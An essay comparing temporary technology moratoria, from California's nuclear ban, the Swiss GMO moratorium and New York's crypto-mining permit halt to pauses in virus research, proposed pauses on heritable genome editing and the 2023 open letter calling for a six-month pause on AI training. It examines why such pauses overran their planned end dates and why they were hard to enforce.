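Section 25524.2 of the California Public Resources Code bars new nuclear fission plants until the California Energy Commission finds that a "demonstrated technology or means" exists for disposing of high-level waste, which is mostly spent reactor fuel, and that the US government has approved it. The commission then reports its finding to the state legislature, where either house can reject it. The law exempted four reactors at two sites, Diablo Canyon and San Onofre.

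In principle, an approved and demonstrated disposal method might be enough to end the ban before any waste went underground, because the statute does not require an open repository. The California Energy Commission's *Nuclear Power Reactors in California* (2020) describes the ban as lasting until the federal government "implements a solution", which sounds more demanding than the statute.

Pacific Gas and Electric, the utility that owns Diablo Canyon, challenged the law in court. Only the federal government may regulate radiation safety, so a state ban based on safety would have been invalid. California gave an economic reason instead. If a plant has nowhere to send its spent fuel, its storage may fill up and it may have to shut down, leaving customers to pay for a plant that produces no power.

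The US Supreme Court upheld the waste condition in *PG & E v. State Energy Comm'n* on 20 April 1983. It did not rule on a companion requirement that the commission check each proposed plant's storage for spent fuel. Tarlock (1983), in *California Need Not Go Nuclear*, notes that the unanimous ruling surprised many observers because the Court sided with the federal nuclear regulator in its two other nuclear cases that term. According to *Preemption*, a summary of the case, a ruling against California would have let utilities determine the state's energy needs.

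The condition remains unmet because the United States has no permanent repository for spent fuel from power plants. In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to investigate. The Department of Energy applied for a licence in 2008, but Nevada fought the project, the Obama administration tried to withdraw the application in 2010, and Congress stopped funding it. Nevada's opposition has thus helped to prolong California's ban. Finland has built a deep repository, which helps to show that the technology exists, but California's law also requires federal approval, which neither the state nor a company that wants to build a reactor there can give.

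The legislature could still repeal or narrow the condition. In 2026 Lisa Calderon, a Democratic member of the state assembly, introduced AB 2647, a bill to exempt "advanced nuclear reactors". The bill defined these partly by better safety features and "reduced waste generation", according to the American Nuclear Society's *California bill looks to craft advanced nuclear exception to moratorium*. Their waste would still need somewhere to go, so the bill would have waived the original condition for these designs without satisfying it. *Ensuring Power Reliability in California* (2026), from the Independent Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called for full repeal.

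AB 2647 failed. Sierra Daily News' *Committee to Bridge the Gap Supports California Nuclear Moratorium* quotes Haakon Williams, director of an advocacy group that opposed the bill, as saying that after fifty years "we remain no closer to a responsible solution". He described the law's condition as a demand for safe disposal, although courts upheld the law as an economic measure.

California's legislators have been more flexible about existing reactors, although these produce the same kind of waste that led the state to bar new ones. Diablo Canyon, now the state's only working commercial nuclear plant, was due to close in 2024 and 2025. The California Public Resources Code's *Section 25548* (2024) puts its share of the state's electricity at about 8.6 percent and keeps open the option of running it longer. In 2015, campaigners proposed a ballot measure to apply the waste condition to Diablo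 Canyon as well, but it never reached the ballot.

It is hard to tell how much construction the ban has prevented. American utilities have ordered few reactors anywhere since the 1970s, mainly because of the cost, so California might have built few or none even without the ban.

### Five extensions in Switzerland

On 27 November 2005, 55 percent of Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on genetically modified organisms in farming, according to Buhl's *EU lockert Gentechnik-Regeln* for the Swiss broadcaster SRF. The Swiss Federal Council's 2021 message to parliament, *Botschaft zur Änderung des Gentechnikgesetzes*, explains that supporters wanted to market Swiss farm produce as free of genetic engineering and to respect public distrust of it. The moratorium bans commercial planting but allows laboratory research and field trials with the usual permits, so that scientists can study the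 risks. Companies may still import approved modified food and animal feed.

| Parliament's decision | New end date | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March 2010 | 27 November 2013 | Let a national research programme finish and give officials time to act on its results |
| 22 March 2013 | Late 2017 | Public opposition, and the value of a farm sector free of genetic engineering |
| 16 June 2017 | 31 December 2021 | The same arguments, with doubts about growing modified and ordinary crops near each other |
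| 18 March 2022 | 31 December 2025 | Time to decide how to regulate gene editing |
| June 2025 | 31 December 2030 | The promised law on gene editing was late |

If the present term runs its course, the five-year moratorium will have lasted twenty-five years.

The Swiss parliament adopted the fourth extension of the genetic engineering moratorium eleven weeks after the previous term ended on 31 December 2021, and made it retroactive to 1 January 2022. The Swiss Federal Council's *Prolongation du moratoire actuel sur le génie génétique* (2025) cites this as a precedent in case the fifth extension also came late. It argues that a retroactive start would cover only a limited period and would not take away any acquired rights.

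The moratorium could be renewed late because it forbids officials to issue licences. Selling modified seed for planting needs a federal licence even without a moratorium, according to the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *Legal bases and requirements*, so farmers still could not simply plant modified maize when the term ran out. By contrast, when the American assault weapons ban expired in 2004, manufacturers could resume sales at once.

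### Why research did not end the Swiss moratorium

The Swiss government started National Research Programme 59, on the benefits and risks of genetically modified plants, in December 2005. In *GMO-free agriculture* (2009), the Federal Council argued for the first extension of the moratorium so that the programme could finish and officials could then settle the rules for planting. The programme's final report was due in mid-2012.

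The programme reported in August 2012. Its researchers found no evidence that genetic engineering itself made the crops they studied harmful to health or the environment. They thought farmers could grow modified and conventional crops in the same country if they kept the two apart, but they expected the varieties then available to bring only modest economic benefits to Swiss farming.

Parliament nevertheless extended the moratorium seven months later, citing public opposition and the moratorium's value as a selling point for Swiss produce. Neither reason depended on the crops being dangerous, so evidence of safety did not address them. Farmers also had little reason to ask for a change because the crops' benefits were modest. The research programme had been a reason for the first extension, but no law tied the end of the moratorium to its findings.

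Parliament also stopped preparing for the moratorium to end. The 2013 extension had instructed the government to write rules, before the term ran out, for keeping modified crops separate from others. In 2016 the government proposed special zones for growing modified crops. Parliament clearly rejected them, extended the moratorium and deleted the instruction. Doubts about separation had been one reason for extending the moratorium, but the government was no longer required to resolve them.

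The doubts have some basis. Schweizer Allianz Gentechfrei, a group that campaigns against modified crops, argues in its study *Koexistenz Herausforderung kleinräumige Schweiz* (2025) that keeping modified and conventional crops separate is barely workable in a country of small, scattered fields, because pollen travels for kilometres. But that would be a reason for a permanent ban or very strict rules rather than another temporary extension, since the fields will be no larger when the next term ends.

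The moratorium has had broad support at each renewal. Before the fourth renewal, 80 percent of the 116 respondents to a government consultation favoured an extension, including all 25 cantons that replied. The federal committee on biological safety opposed it, as did Agroscope, the government's agricultural research centre. The main academic and research funding bodies took no position, saying that the decision was not based on scientific criteria.

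Unlike most restraints on technology, the Swiss moratorium on modified crops has organised defenders, farmers' organisations that see it as good for business. *Verlängerung des bestehenden Gentechnik-Moratoriums* (2024), a report by a parliamentary committee, the Kommission für Wissenschaft, Bildung und Kultur des Nationalrates, found no discernible effect on the Swiss economy. Few farmers want the modified crops that exist now, so the ban could do more economic harm if someone develops one they do want. After the fourth extension, the United States and Canada called the moratorium protectionist and said it broke world trade rules.

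### Gene editing and the Swiss deadline

Older genetic engineering usually inserts a gene from another species, such as a bacterial gene in maize. Gene editing with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, can make a small change without adding foreign DNA. The Swiss government concluded that edited plants legally count as genetically modified organisms, so the moratorium covers them too.

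Enforcement is harder for edited plants. An inserted gene leaves a distinctive sequence, which laboratories can identify with 99.9 percent reliability. A small edit can look the same as a natural mutation, or as one that breeders produced with radiation or chemicals, which the law has long allowed. If a wheat plant resists mildew because of one altered DNA letter, a test may confirm the alteration but generally cannot show how it arose. An inspector then has to rely on the breeder's records.

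When parliament adopted the fourth extension, it ordered the government to submit a draft law by mid-2024 that would allow some edited plants, depending on their risk. The government postponed the bill to mid-2025, partly to study a European Union proposal. It then decided to write a separate law and postponed the bill again, to early 2026. By November 2025, it had promised a bill by the end of June 2026.

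The parliamentary committee responded to these delays by proposing a two-year extension of the moratorium. The government wanted five years so it would not have to ask again if parliament took longer than expected. It argued that the new law could exempt edited plants from the moratorium before 2030 while the ban on other modified crops continued. The National Council, the lower house, agreed to five years in March 2025 by 153 votes to 42, Swissinfo reported, and the upper house followed in June. Both had rejected shorter terms for the newer techniques, according to the dairy farmers' association SMP (2025). The longer term was prudent given the government's record, but it removed a deadline that would have pressed the government to finish the law.

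The European Union acted first, adopting its rules on gene-edited plants on 17 June 2026, according to naturalsciences.ch's *New regulation in the EU*. The rules will treat plants much like ordinary varieties if their edits could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. Before the final vote, Buhl expected the rules to apply after two years and to require labels on the seed of these plants but not on food.

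Switzerland buys much of its seed from the EU, and each recognises the other's varieties as long as they are not genetically modified. Once the rules apply, a variety that counts as ordinary in France could still be illegal to plant in Switzerland. The seed labels should help Swiss officials identify such varieties, but the officials would depend on a foreign system for information they cannot get from laboratory tests.

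Industry wants Switzerland to follow the EU on edited crops. The chemical and life sciences lobby scienceindustries says in *New breeding methods* (2026) that the draft Swiss law is so strict that it would make edited crops impossible in practice. The supermarket chains Coop and Migros, which have long chosen not to sell conventionally modified food, now belong to an association that wants edited plants approved.

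Opponents of modified crops submitted a popular initiative with 137,000 signatures in early 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss anti-GMO initiative handed in at Bern*. The initiative would require labels on modified products and a full risk assessment of every modified organism, and could lead to a national vote. In September 2026, ETH Zurich's *Bruno Studer, when will we see drought-tolerant CRISPR crops in Swiss fields*, an article by a plant breeder at the university, said Switzerland had missed its opportunity to change course.

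### New York's two-year permit halt

Some cryptocurrencies, including bitcoin, use a method called proof of work, in which computers compete to solve mathematical puzzles and the winner earns new coins. The computers use a lot of electricity, and some companies have put them beside power plants that burn fossil fuels. On 22 November 2022 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law that barred the state for two years from issuing or renewing air permits for fossil-fuel plants that power these computers.

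The law applied only to mining that took power directly from a plant burning carbon-based fuel, on the customer's side of the electricity meter, according to *Cryptic No More* (2025), an article from the law firm Arnold & Porter. Miners could still buy power from the grid, even if a gas plant had generated it.

The law also required the state's environment department to study the mining industry's electricity use, emissions and effects on water. Earthjustice's *New York State Cryptomining Moratorium Expires in One Month* (2024), a press release from an environmental law group that had campaigned for the halt, reports that the study was due on 22 November 2023, which would have given legislators a year to read it and decide what to do. But in April 2024 the New York State Department of Environmental Conservation (2024) had only just published the study's final scope, which sets out the questions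 to examine. The study was still unfinished a month before the halt was due to expire.

The halt apparently lapsed on schedule without an extension from the legislature, since Arnold & Porter still gave November 2024 as its end date nine months later. The Cambridge city council had faced the same problem in 1976, when its review board on recombinant DNA needed more time, but the council extended its moratorium until the board finished.

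The drafters could have tied the end of the halt to the study. If the halt had been set to end one year after publication, it would have ended in November 2024 as planned with the study on time, or in November 2026 with the study two years late. But a slow or reluctant department could then have prolonged the halt indefinitely, as the lack of federal approval has done in California. A final deadline, say four years after signing, would have limited that risk.

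The halt did not stop the best-known mine of this kind, even while it was in force. Greenidge Generation mines bitcoin at a former coal plant in the Finger Lakes that now burns gas. In June 2022, before the halt began, the state refused to renew its air permit because of the plant's effect on the state's climate targets. Earthjustice's *Another Decision Upholds Denial of Cryptominer Greenidge Generation's Air Permit* describes an administrative ruling that upheld the refusal, citing both the halt and the planned study in support. Greenidge kept operating while it appealed. In November 2024, days before the halt expired, a court rejected the state's attempt to close the plant (Offenhartz, *New York judge rejects state efforts to shutter bitcoin mine*, Associated Press, 2024).

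## Pauses in virus research and genome editing since 2012

New York's halt on cryptocurrency mining permits apparently lapsed before the accompanying study was finished. Pauses in virus research since 2012, by contrast, lasted longer than planned because the people who imposed them tied the restart to new rules, and those rules came late. Scientists have also called for a moratorium on heritable genome editing, which alters the DNA of a future child and that child's descendants, but governments have never jointly adopted one.

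### The H5N1 pause of 2012

By 2011, the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily between people. Late that year a US advisory panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, reviewed two unpublished papers by teams that had made the virus transmissible between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human flu. The board recommended that the journals leave out details that could help someone misuse the work. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, notes that the board had no legal power to control publication. In March 2012 the board reversed its advice and supported publishing revised versions in full, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other.

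On 20 January 2012, during the dispute, 39 influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause. Grady (2012), in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, found only one American precedent, the recombinant DNA moratorium of the 1970s. According to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012), the pause covered research leading to H5N1 viruses that spread more easily among mammals, and experiments with the viruses already shown to spread between ferrets.

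The researchers wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and their safety measures, and for governments to review their policies. They had no control over how quickly governments acted. CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* reported that Michael Osterholm, a member of the advisory board, welcomed the pause but thought it "overambitious" to expect an international plan in 60 days.

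The researchers dropped their 60-day limit within a month. At a meeting on 16 and 17 February, the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended that the pause continue until the relevant authorities had fully clarified the safety and security conditions for further work. The researchers agreed, so the end of the pause now depended on governments instead of a fixed date. Nobody had settled which authorities had to clarify the conditions, or what would happen if some countries decided sooner than others.

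Countries moved at different speeds and reached different conclusions. Canada decided that H5N1 viruses able to spread efficiently between people required laboratories at the highest containment level. Dutch advisers told their government that the enhanced version of the next level down, which one of the two teams already used, was still adequate. The United States was still reviewing its conditions in October 2012, when three leading flu researchers, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, called for work to resume. Their paper, *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended*, argued that it was unreasonable to wait until every country had made a final decision.

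The pause ended on 23 January 2013, a year after it began. In *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, a letter signed by 40 scientists, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2013) wrote that the pause's aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others". They said researchers had explained the benefits of the work in publications and meetings and set out their safety measures. The WHO had issued recommendations on laboratory safety, and authorities in several countries had reviewed the conditions for the work.

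The letter asked scientists not to restart the research in countries that had not yet decided on conditions for it. This applied to the United States, the largest funder of influenza research according to the Los Angeles Times' *Controversial bird flu research to resume*, and to American-funded work abroad. The signatories held that nobody should do such research without oversight and all the necessary approvals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, a University of Wisconsin virologist who led one of the two teams, helped declare an end to the pause, but his American laboratory therefore still had to observe it.

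Lifting the pause country by country meant that one slow government could not delay research everywhere else. But an escaped flu virus could spread beyond the countries that had approved the research, so people elsewhere would bear some of the risk before their own governments had decided. The researchers replied that delay was also risky, because H5N1 was evolving in nature and might become transmissible among mammals on its own. They had a strong interest in accepting that argument, and nobody outside the group had to confirm that the pause had met its aims.

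The American research agency NIH issued its framework for funding H5N1 research four weeks later. Funding now required a review above the level of the funding agency. Reviewers had to find, among other things, that the virus could arise naturally and that no safer method would answer the same question.

### The American funding pause of 2014

In 2014 US government laboratories admitted a series of accidents. Workers had shipped live anthrax bacteria that were supposed to be inactivated, found vials of smallpox virus that should have been removed or destroyed decades earlier, and contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with H5N1. None involved a deliberately enhanced virus, but the accidents cast doubt on laboratories whose safety procedures should have been among the best in the country. One group of scientists called for limits on creating potential pandemic viruses until someone had objectively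 assessed the risks. Another group, including the leaders of the two ferret studies, replied that the work was safe and essential.

On 17 October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for projects reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the respiratory route, in mammals. (SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses.) Officials called such projects "gain-of-function" research, a term that generally covers any change that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability.

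The U.S. Government (2014) announced the pause without an end date. It promised to declare the pause over once a review had led to a new policy on this research and it had adopted that policy. It aimed to finish in less than a year, with six months for the advisory board's recommendations and three for the policy. The head of a funding agency could exempt research that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security.

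NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might cover. The U.S. Government (2014) explained in November that it had stopped affected contract work but was only asking researchers with existing grants to pause. The final count was 21 projects, 10 of which received exemptions, NIH director Francis Collins said in Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Some flu and MERS studies resumed within about two months, according to *NIH Resumes MERS, Flu Studies* (Root, 2014). If nearly half the projects qualified for exemptions as urgently necessary, the pause probably covered too much, or officials applied the exception generously.

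The other 11 projects waited more than three years. By then they were "probably obsolete", Collins said in a *Science* interview quoted in Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. The government had expected the pause to last a year, but for those researchers it may have amounted to a cancellation.

The review took longer than planned. The National Academies held symposia in December 2014 and March 2016, and a private contractor, Gryphon Scientific, delivered an analysis of the risks and benefits in April 2016. The advisory board made its recommendations the next month, more than a year late. The White House science office turned them into guidance in January 2017, but each department had to set up its own review process before it could lift the pause. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, took another eleven months to do so.

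On 19 December 2017 HHS published its framework, known as P3CO, and NIH lifted its pause the same day in NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). The framework covered proposals reasonably expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that was likely both to spread uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. Reviewers outside the funding agency considered whether:

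- the pathogen was a credible source of a future human pandemic;
- the potential benefits to society justified the risks;
- any safer method would be equally effective.

Epstein considers the first criterion the most important. If a pathogen is very unlikely to arise outside the laboratory, research on it offers little protection, and the main danger comes from the research itself.

Collins said the framework was not a particularly significant change, because NIH had continued to assess and fund some of these experiments during the pause. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who had warned about laboratory accidents, called it "a small step forward" but thought a proper review should reject such experiments. He also wanted the moratorium to cover privately funded work.

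HHS reviewed only four projects under the framework in seven years. It approved two that the 2014 pause had halted, after changes to reduce their risks. It funded a third without its most dangerous part and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might create pathogens of this kind, though some of the 63 may have worked at the same institution. Epstein concludes that either many respondents misunderstood the definition or most of this research was not being reviewed.

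Whether the 2014 pause covered an experiment depended on what the experiment could reasonably be expected to produce, and the agency funding it made that judgement. NIH decided that the pause did not cover a grant supporting coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, though it required the work to stop if a modified virus grew much faster than the original. After the COVID-19 pandemic began in Wuhan, critics said the pause should have applied. NIH says the viruses in that project were too different from the pandemic virus to have produced it. The pandemic virus's origin remains unresolved.

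No other department issued an equivalent framework, so according to Epstein, the 2014 pause stayed in force in the rest of the government.

### The order of May 2025

The Biden administration issued a broader policy in May 2024 to replace the 2017 rules and gave institutions a year to prepare. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May President Donald Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

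Trump's order, White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), set three deadlines for the White House science office:

| Task | Time allowed | Date due |
|---|---|---|
| New rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA and similar material | 90 days | 3 August 2025 |
| New policy on research with dangerous pathogens | 120 days | 2 September 2025 |
| Strategy for dangerous research without federal funding | 180 days | 1 November 2025 |

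Until the new policy was ready, agencies were to follow guidance on suspending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The order required the suspension to last "at least until" the policy was complete, so finishing the policy would not automatically restart the research. The 2014 announcement, by contrast, had committed the government to ending its pause once it had a policy. Trump also directed agencies to end funding for such research in China and other "countries of concern", with no provision for restarting it.

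The replacement policy appeared more than ten months late. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* reports that it was dated 20 July 2026 and that NIH announced it on 28 July. It turns the suspension into a lasting rule by prohibiting federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. A project that might fall within the definition can still get funding after reviews by its institution, the government and an independent body. The policy covers any biological agent that could produce the listed dangerous outcomes, whereas the 2014 pause covered only three kinds of virus. Agencies had up to 120 days to issue their own guidance, so researchers could still be waiting for details in November.

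All three restraints on virus research lasted longer than planned.

| Restraint | Planned time | Actual time |
|---|---|---|
| H5N1 pause, January 2012 | 60 days | 369 days |
| US funding pause, October 2014 | Less than a year | 3 years and 2 months, for HHS |
| US order, May 2025 | 120 days to a new policy | 441 days to a new policy |

These delays mostly burdened researchers, whose work stayed on hold while officials missed the American deadlines. The officials faced no comparable penalty. Exemptions eased some of the burden on researchers in 2014 but made the pause less complete.

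### Proposals to pause heritable genome editing

In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said that nobody should use heritable editing in the clinic until scientists had resolved the safety issues and there was a consensus in favour, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui nevertheless announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited with CRISPR. He later went to prison in China.

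In March 2019, *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*, by Lander, Baylis and colleagues, proposed a global moratorium on creating children from edited embryos, eggs or sperm. Its eighteen signatories, scientists and ethicists from seven countries, included Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, who helped develop CRISPR, and Paul Berg, who had led the 1974 appeal to pause recombinant DNA work. The Hastings Center's *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing* explains that laboratory research could continue, as could treatments that edit a patient's non-reproductive cells.

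The proposal began with a fixed period in which no country would allow heritable editing. Genetic Literacy Project's *Top CRISPR researchers want global moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019) quotes the group as saying that five years "might be appropriate". After that, each country could decide for itself, but it would have pledged not to allow any use unless it met conditions including a compelling clinical case and a consensus in society, according to European Scientist's *Scientists call for a moratorium on heritable gene editing*. Countries were also to act openly and respect opinion in other countries. The group preferred voluntary national pledges to a treaty.

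Heritable editing would therefore not have become generally permissible when the five years ended. A government that did nothing would still be bound by its pledge, and one that wanted to go ahead would have to show that it had met the conditions. But the proposal left each country to decide for itself, and governments could disagree about whether a clinical case was "compelling".

Governments did not adopt the proposal as a common moratorium, though some later writers wrote as if they had. *Germline genome editing of human IVF embryos*, a commentary by a medical ethicist, describes a five-year international moratorium and discusses proposed criteria for clinical trials once it expires. The ethicist considers those criteria too strict and fears they would stifle a promising science. As with the Antarctic mining ban, people had started planning for an expiry that had no legal effect, though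 in this case there was also no international ban in force.

In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT), the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which represents the cell and gene therapy industry, called for a ten-year moratorium. They had discussed the subject at a conference in Washington that March (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). ISCT (2025) gave three reasons: too little evidence of safety, few medical uses that other therapies could not soon serve, and no global agreement on the ethics.

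These organisations' members work on gene therapies for existing patients, so they would lose little from the moratorium and might suffer if a scandal over edited babies damaged public trust in their field. Their support for a long pause is therefore less surprising than support from scientists who would have to give up their own experiments, though their safety concerns may still be valid.

### Objections and replies

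Neither proposal came with a means of enforcement. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes that the 2025 statement has no legal force and is meant to guide national legislatures. Supporters can reply that guidance is useful where lawmakers have not yet written clear rules. He Jiankui's case supports both sides, because an international statement failed to deter him but a national government punished him. A moratorium among scientists is therefore likely to work mainly by persuading governments to legislate.

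The length of a moratorium is also hard to justify, because no one knows whether editing will be safe in five or ten years, and no one can set a date for agreement on the ethics. In June 2025 Gizmodo's *When Will Genetically Modifying Our Children Go Mainstream?* asked whether people would ever be ready, and how they would know. The 2019 proposal partly addresses this because its conditions would still apply after the five years, which only had to be long enough for countries to discuss a framework. A ten-year moratorium without such conditions would depend much more on choosing the right length.

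A further objection is that the United States, countries across Europe and much of the rest of the world already ban heritable editing, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Gene Therapy Organizations Call for 10-Year Ban on Heritable Genome Editing*. A temporary moratorium adds little in those places, and might weaken a permanent ban by suggesting that the practice will become acceptable in ten years. Supporters of a moratorium can answer that a company could still operate in any country that allows heritable editing, and that some national bans are less secure than they look. The American ban depends on a clause in annual spending laws that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications, so Congress has to keep renewing it.

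Experts also disagreed about whether a moratorium was the right approach. A 2017 report from the US National Academies had recommended neither a moratorium nor a ban, and suggested that heritable editing might one day be acceptable for some serious diseases. Jennifer Doudna, another pioneer of CRISPR, criticised the 2019 call, while Collins strongly backed it, according to BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline*. In November 2025 the three gene therapy organisations repeated their call in response to commercial efforts to normalise heritable editing. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) rejected the claim that "the technology is ready" and asked for enforceable global governance.

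### What funders can stop

The American government could pause virus research in 2014 without a new law because it funded the research. The pause also affected foreign laboratories that used American money. Ron Fouchier, who led the other ferret study at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, had to put bird flu proposals on hold, and in December 2017 he hoped to resubmit them. But a laboratory funded by another government or a private sponsor could continue, and the United States could only encourage it to pause.

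Epstein points out that extending the rules to private work would require new legislation or new regulations under an existing law. When Congress ordered a government-wide policy on enhanced pathogens in 2022, it limited the policy to federally funded research. In a 2025 order, Trump acknowledged the same gap and told officials to propose legislation if their strategy for privately funded research needed more legal authority.

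A funder can still influence private work at an institution that depends on its grants. Under the 2025 order, an institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for life science grants for up to five years. The 2026 policy also requires funded institutions to monitor some research that the government does not pay for.

Suppose a university receives $200 million a year in federal life science grants, and a private sponsor offers it $2 million for a project that would violate its grant terms. A five-year exclusion from grants would cost the university $1 billion, so on financial grounds it should refuse if it thinks the chance of exclusion is more than 2 in 1,000. A company with no federal grants would lose nothing from the same penalty, however likely it was to be caught.

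Funding rules have limited power over heritable editing because the groups that worried ISCT in 2025 were commercial. Cutting off grants would not stop a privately financed clinic. A government could refuse the clinic a licence or prosecute its staff, but the clinic might then move to a country with weaker laws.

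## The 2023 call for a six-month pause on AI training

The US government could pause virus research because it paid for it. Companies fund the largest AI systems themselves, so no funding agency can pause that work in the same way. In the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, asked all AI laboratories to voluntarily pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then the most capable language model available, and OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, had released it the week before.

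No company paused in response and no government ordered a pause, so when the six months ran out there was no pause to expire.

The letter is dated 22 March but made the news on 29 March, when it had more than 1,100 signatories, according to Fortune (2023). By September it had over 30,000. The signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and two prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, whom the institute had consulted on the text. Several researchers at Google's DeepMind laboratory signed, but the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not. Most signatories were therefore asking other people to stop, whereas the biologists of 1974 and the flu researchers of 2012 had offered to put off their own experiments.

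### What the letter asked for and what it left open

The institute wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". If the companies could not arrange one quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research and the use of existing products could continue.

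"More powerful than GPT-4" was hard to measure. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the date on the letter, proposed using a training run's total computation as a proxy and pausing runs above some threshold, but did not specify the threshold. GPT-4 was an awkward reference point because OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation its training had used.

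*Policymaking in the Pause*, an April 2023 brief from the Future of Life Institute, gives an outside estimate that training GPT-4 took about eight times as much computation as training the next largest model. By that estimate, a threshold at GPT-4's level would have stopped OpenAI from training anything larger but let every other developer increase its computation at least eightfold. The threshold would also have become less reliable over time. If better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given ability, a model just under the threshold could perform like one trained with nearly twice as much computation as GPT-4.

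The letter did not name anyone to verify the pause. The outside experts it mentioned were to audit the safety protocols, not to check whether anyone was training a larger model. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, later pointed out that the largest data centres are visible from space. But a photograph of one doesn't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

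The terms for resuming were also unclear. The letter asked for a pause of "at least" six months but did not specify what would happen afterwards if the protocols were unfinished. A company could have argued that it was free to resume in September. In its April brief, however, the institute described the pause as lasting until laboratories had protocols that made their systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. Under that reading, the pause had no end date and could have lasted for years. Neither document named a body to decide whether the protocols met that standard. The government moratorium had no stated length.

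### Why six months?

The FAQ does not base the six-month figure on how long any of the planned work would take. The institute's "central hope" was that companies racing each other would stop to coordinate on how to proceed more safely. It also wanted governments to create regulators, track large concentrations of computing power, require audits, and make developers liable for harm. It conceded that these measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but thought the pause could help build political will for them.

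The FAQ also sought to reassure people who feared losing a race, arguing that six months was too short for anyone else to catch up. The length therefore seems to have been based more on what companies might accept than on what the work required. The organisers cited the Asilomar conference and pauses in gain-of-function research and human germline modification as precedents, although governments had never jointly paused germline modification.

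### Objections and replies

Critics who thought six months was too short were largely right about regulation. The European Union already had a draft AI law when the letter appeared, but the European Parliament did not adopt it until March 2024. A technical agreement among a few companies might have been quicker, but nobody had shown that any protocol could make a system safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

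Others doubted that anyone could enforce a pause. Aidan Gomez, who ran the AI company Cohere, called it "not plausibly implementable" (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called it a collective action problem, in effect a prisoner's dilemma among companies. The institute replied that this was why it had asked all the leading companies to stop together. It believed the companies would like a pause themselves, and that a joint public commitment would relieve the pressure to continue.

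The institute also argued that computing power is easier to monitor than data, talent or algorithms. Training the most advanced models took thousands of specialised chips running for months, and few companies made such chips. In its April brief, the institute proposed that governments monitor data centres, make chip suppliers and cloud companies check who their customers are, and require chips that can alert regulators to unauthorised training. The proposal answers the claim that enforcement is impossible in principle, but no government had such a system in 2023, and building one would probably have taken longer than the pause.

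Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google that year to warn about AI but opposed the pause because "the research will happen in China if it doesn't happen here." The institute replied that others could not catch up in six months, and that nobody wins by building a system they cannot control. According to Madhav's *Summary* of a podcast recorded hours before the letter came out, Tegmark called the competition a "suicide race." He later added that China had restrained its technology companies more than the United States had, because the Communist Party feared losing control.

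The first part of this reply conflicts with the April brief. A six-month pause might be too short for rivals to catch up, but a pause lasting until systems are safe beyond a reasonable doubt would probably be longer and might give rivals enough time. The institute's stronger answer was that the pause should include all key actors, but no Chinese company or government agency had agreed to take part.

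Critics also complained that talk of extinction distracted people from harms AI was already causing. Gomez called debating human extinction "an absurd use of our time". The institute answered that the two concerns were compatible, and listed discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs among the harms it wanted to address. Its proposals for audits and liability would have applied to such harms, but the pause itself would have done little about them because it would have left every existing system in use.

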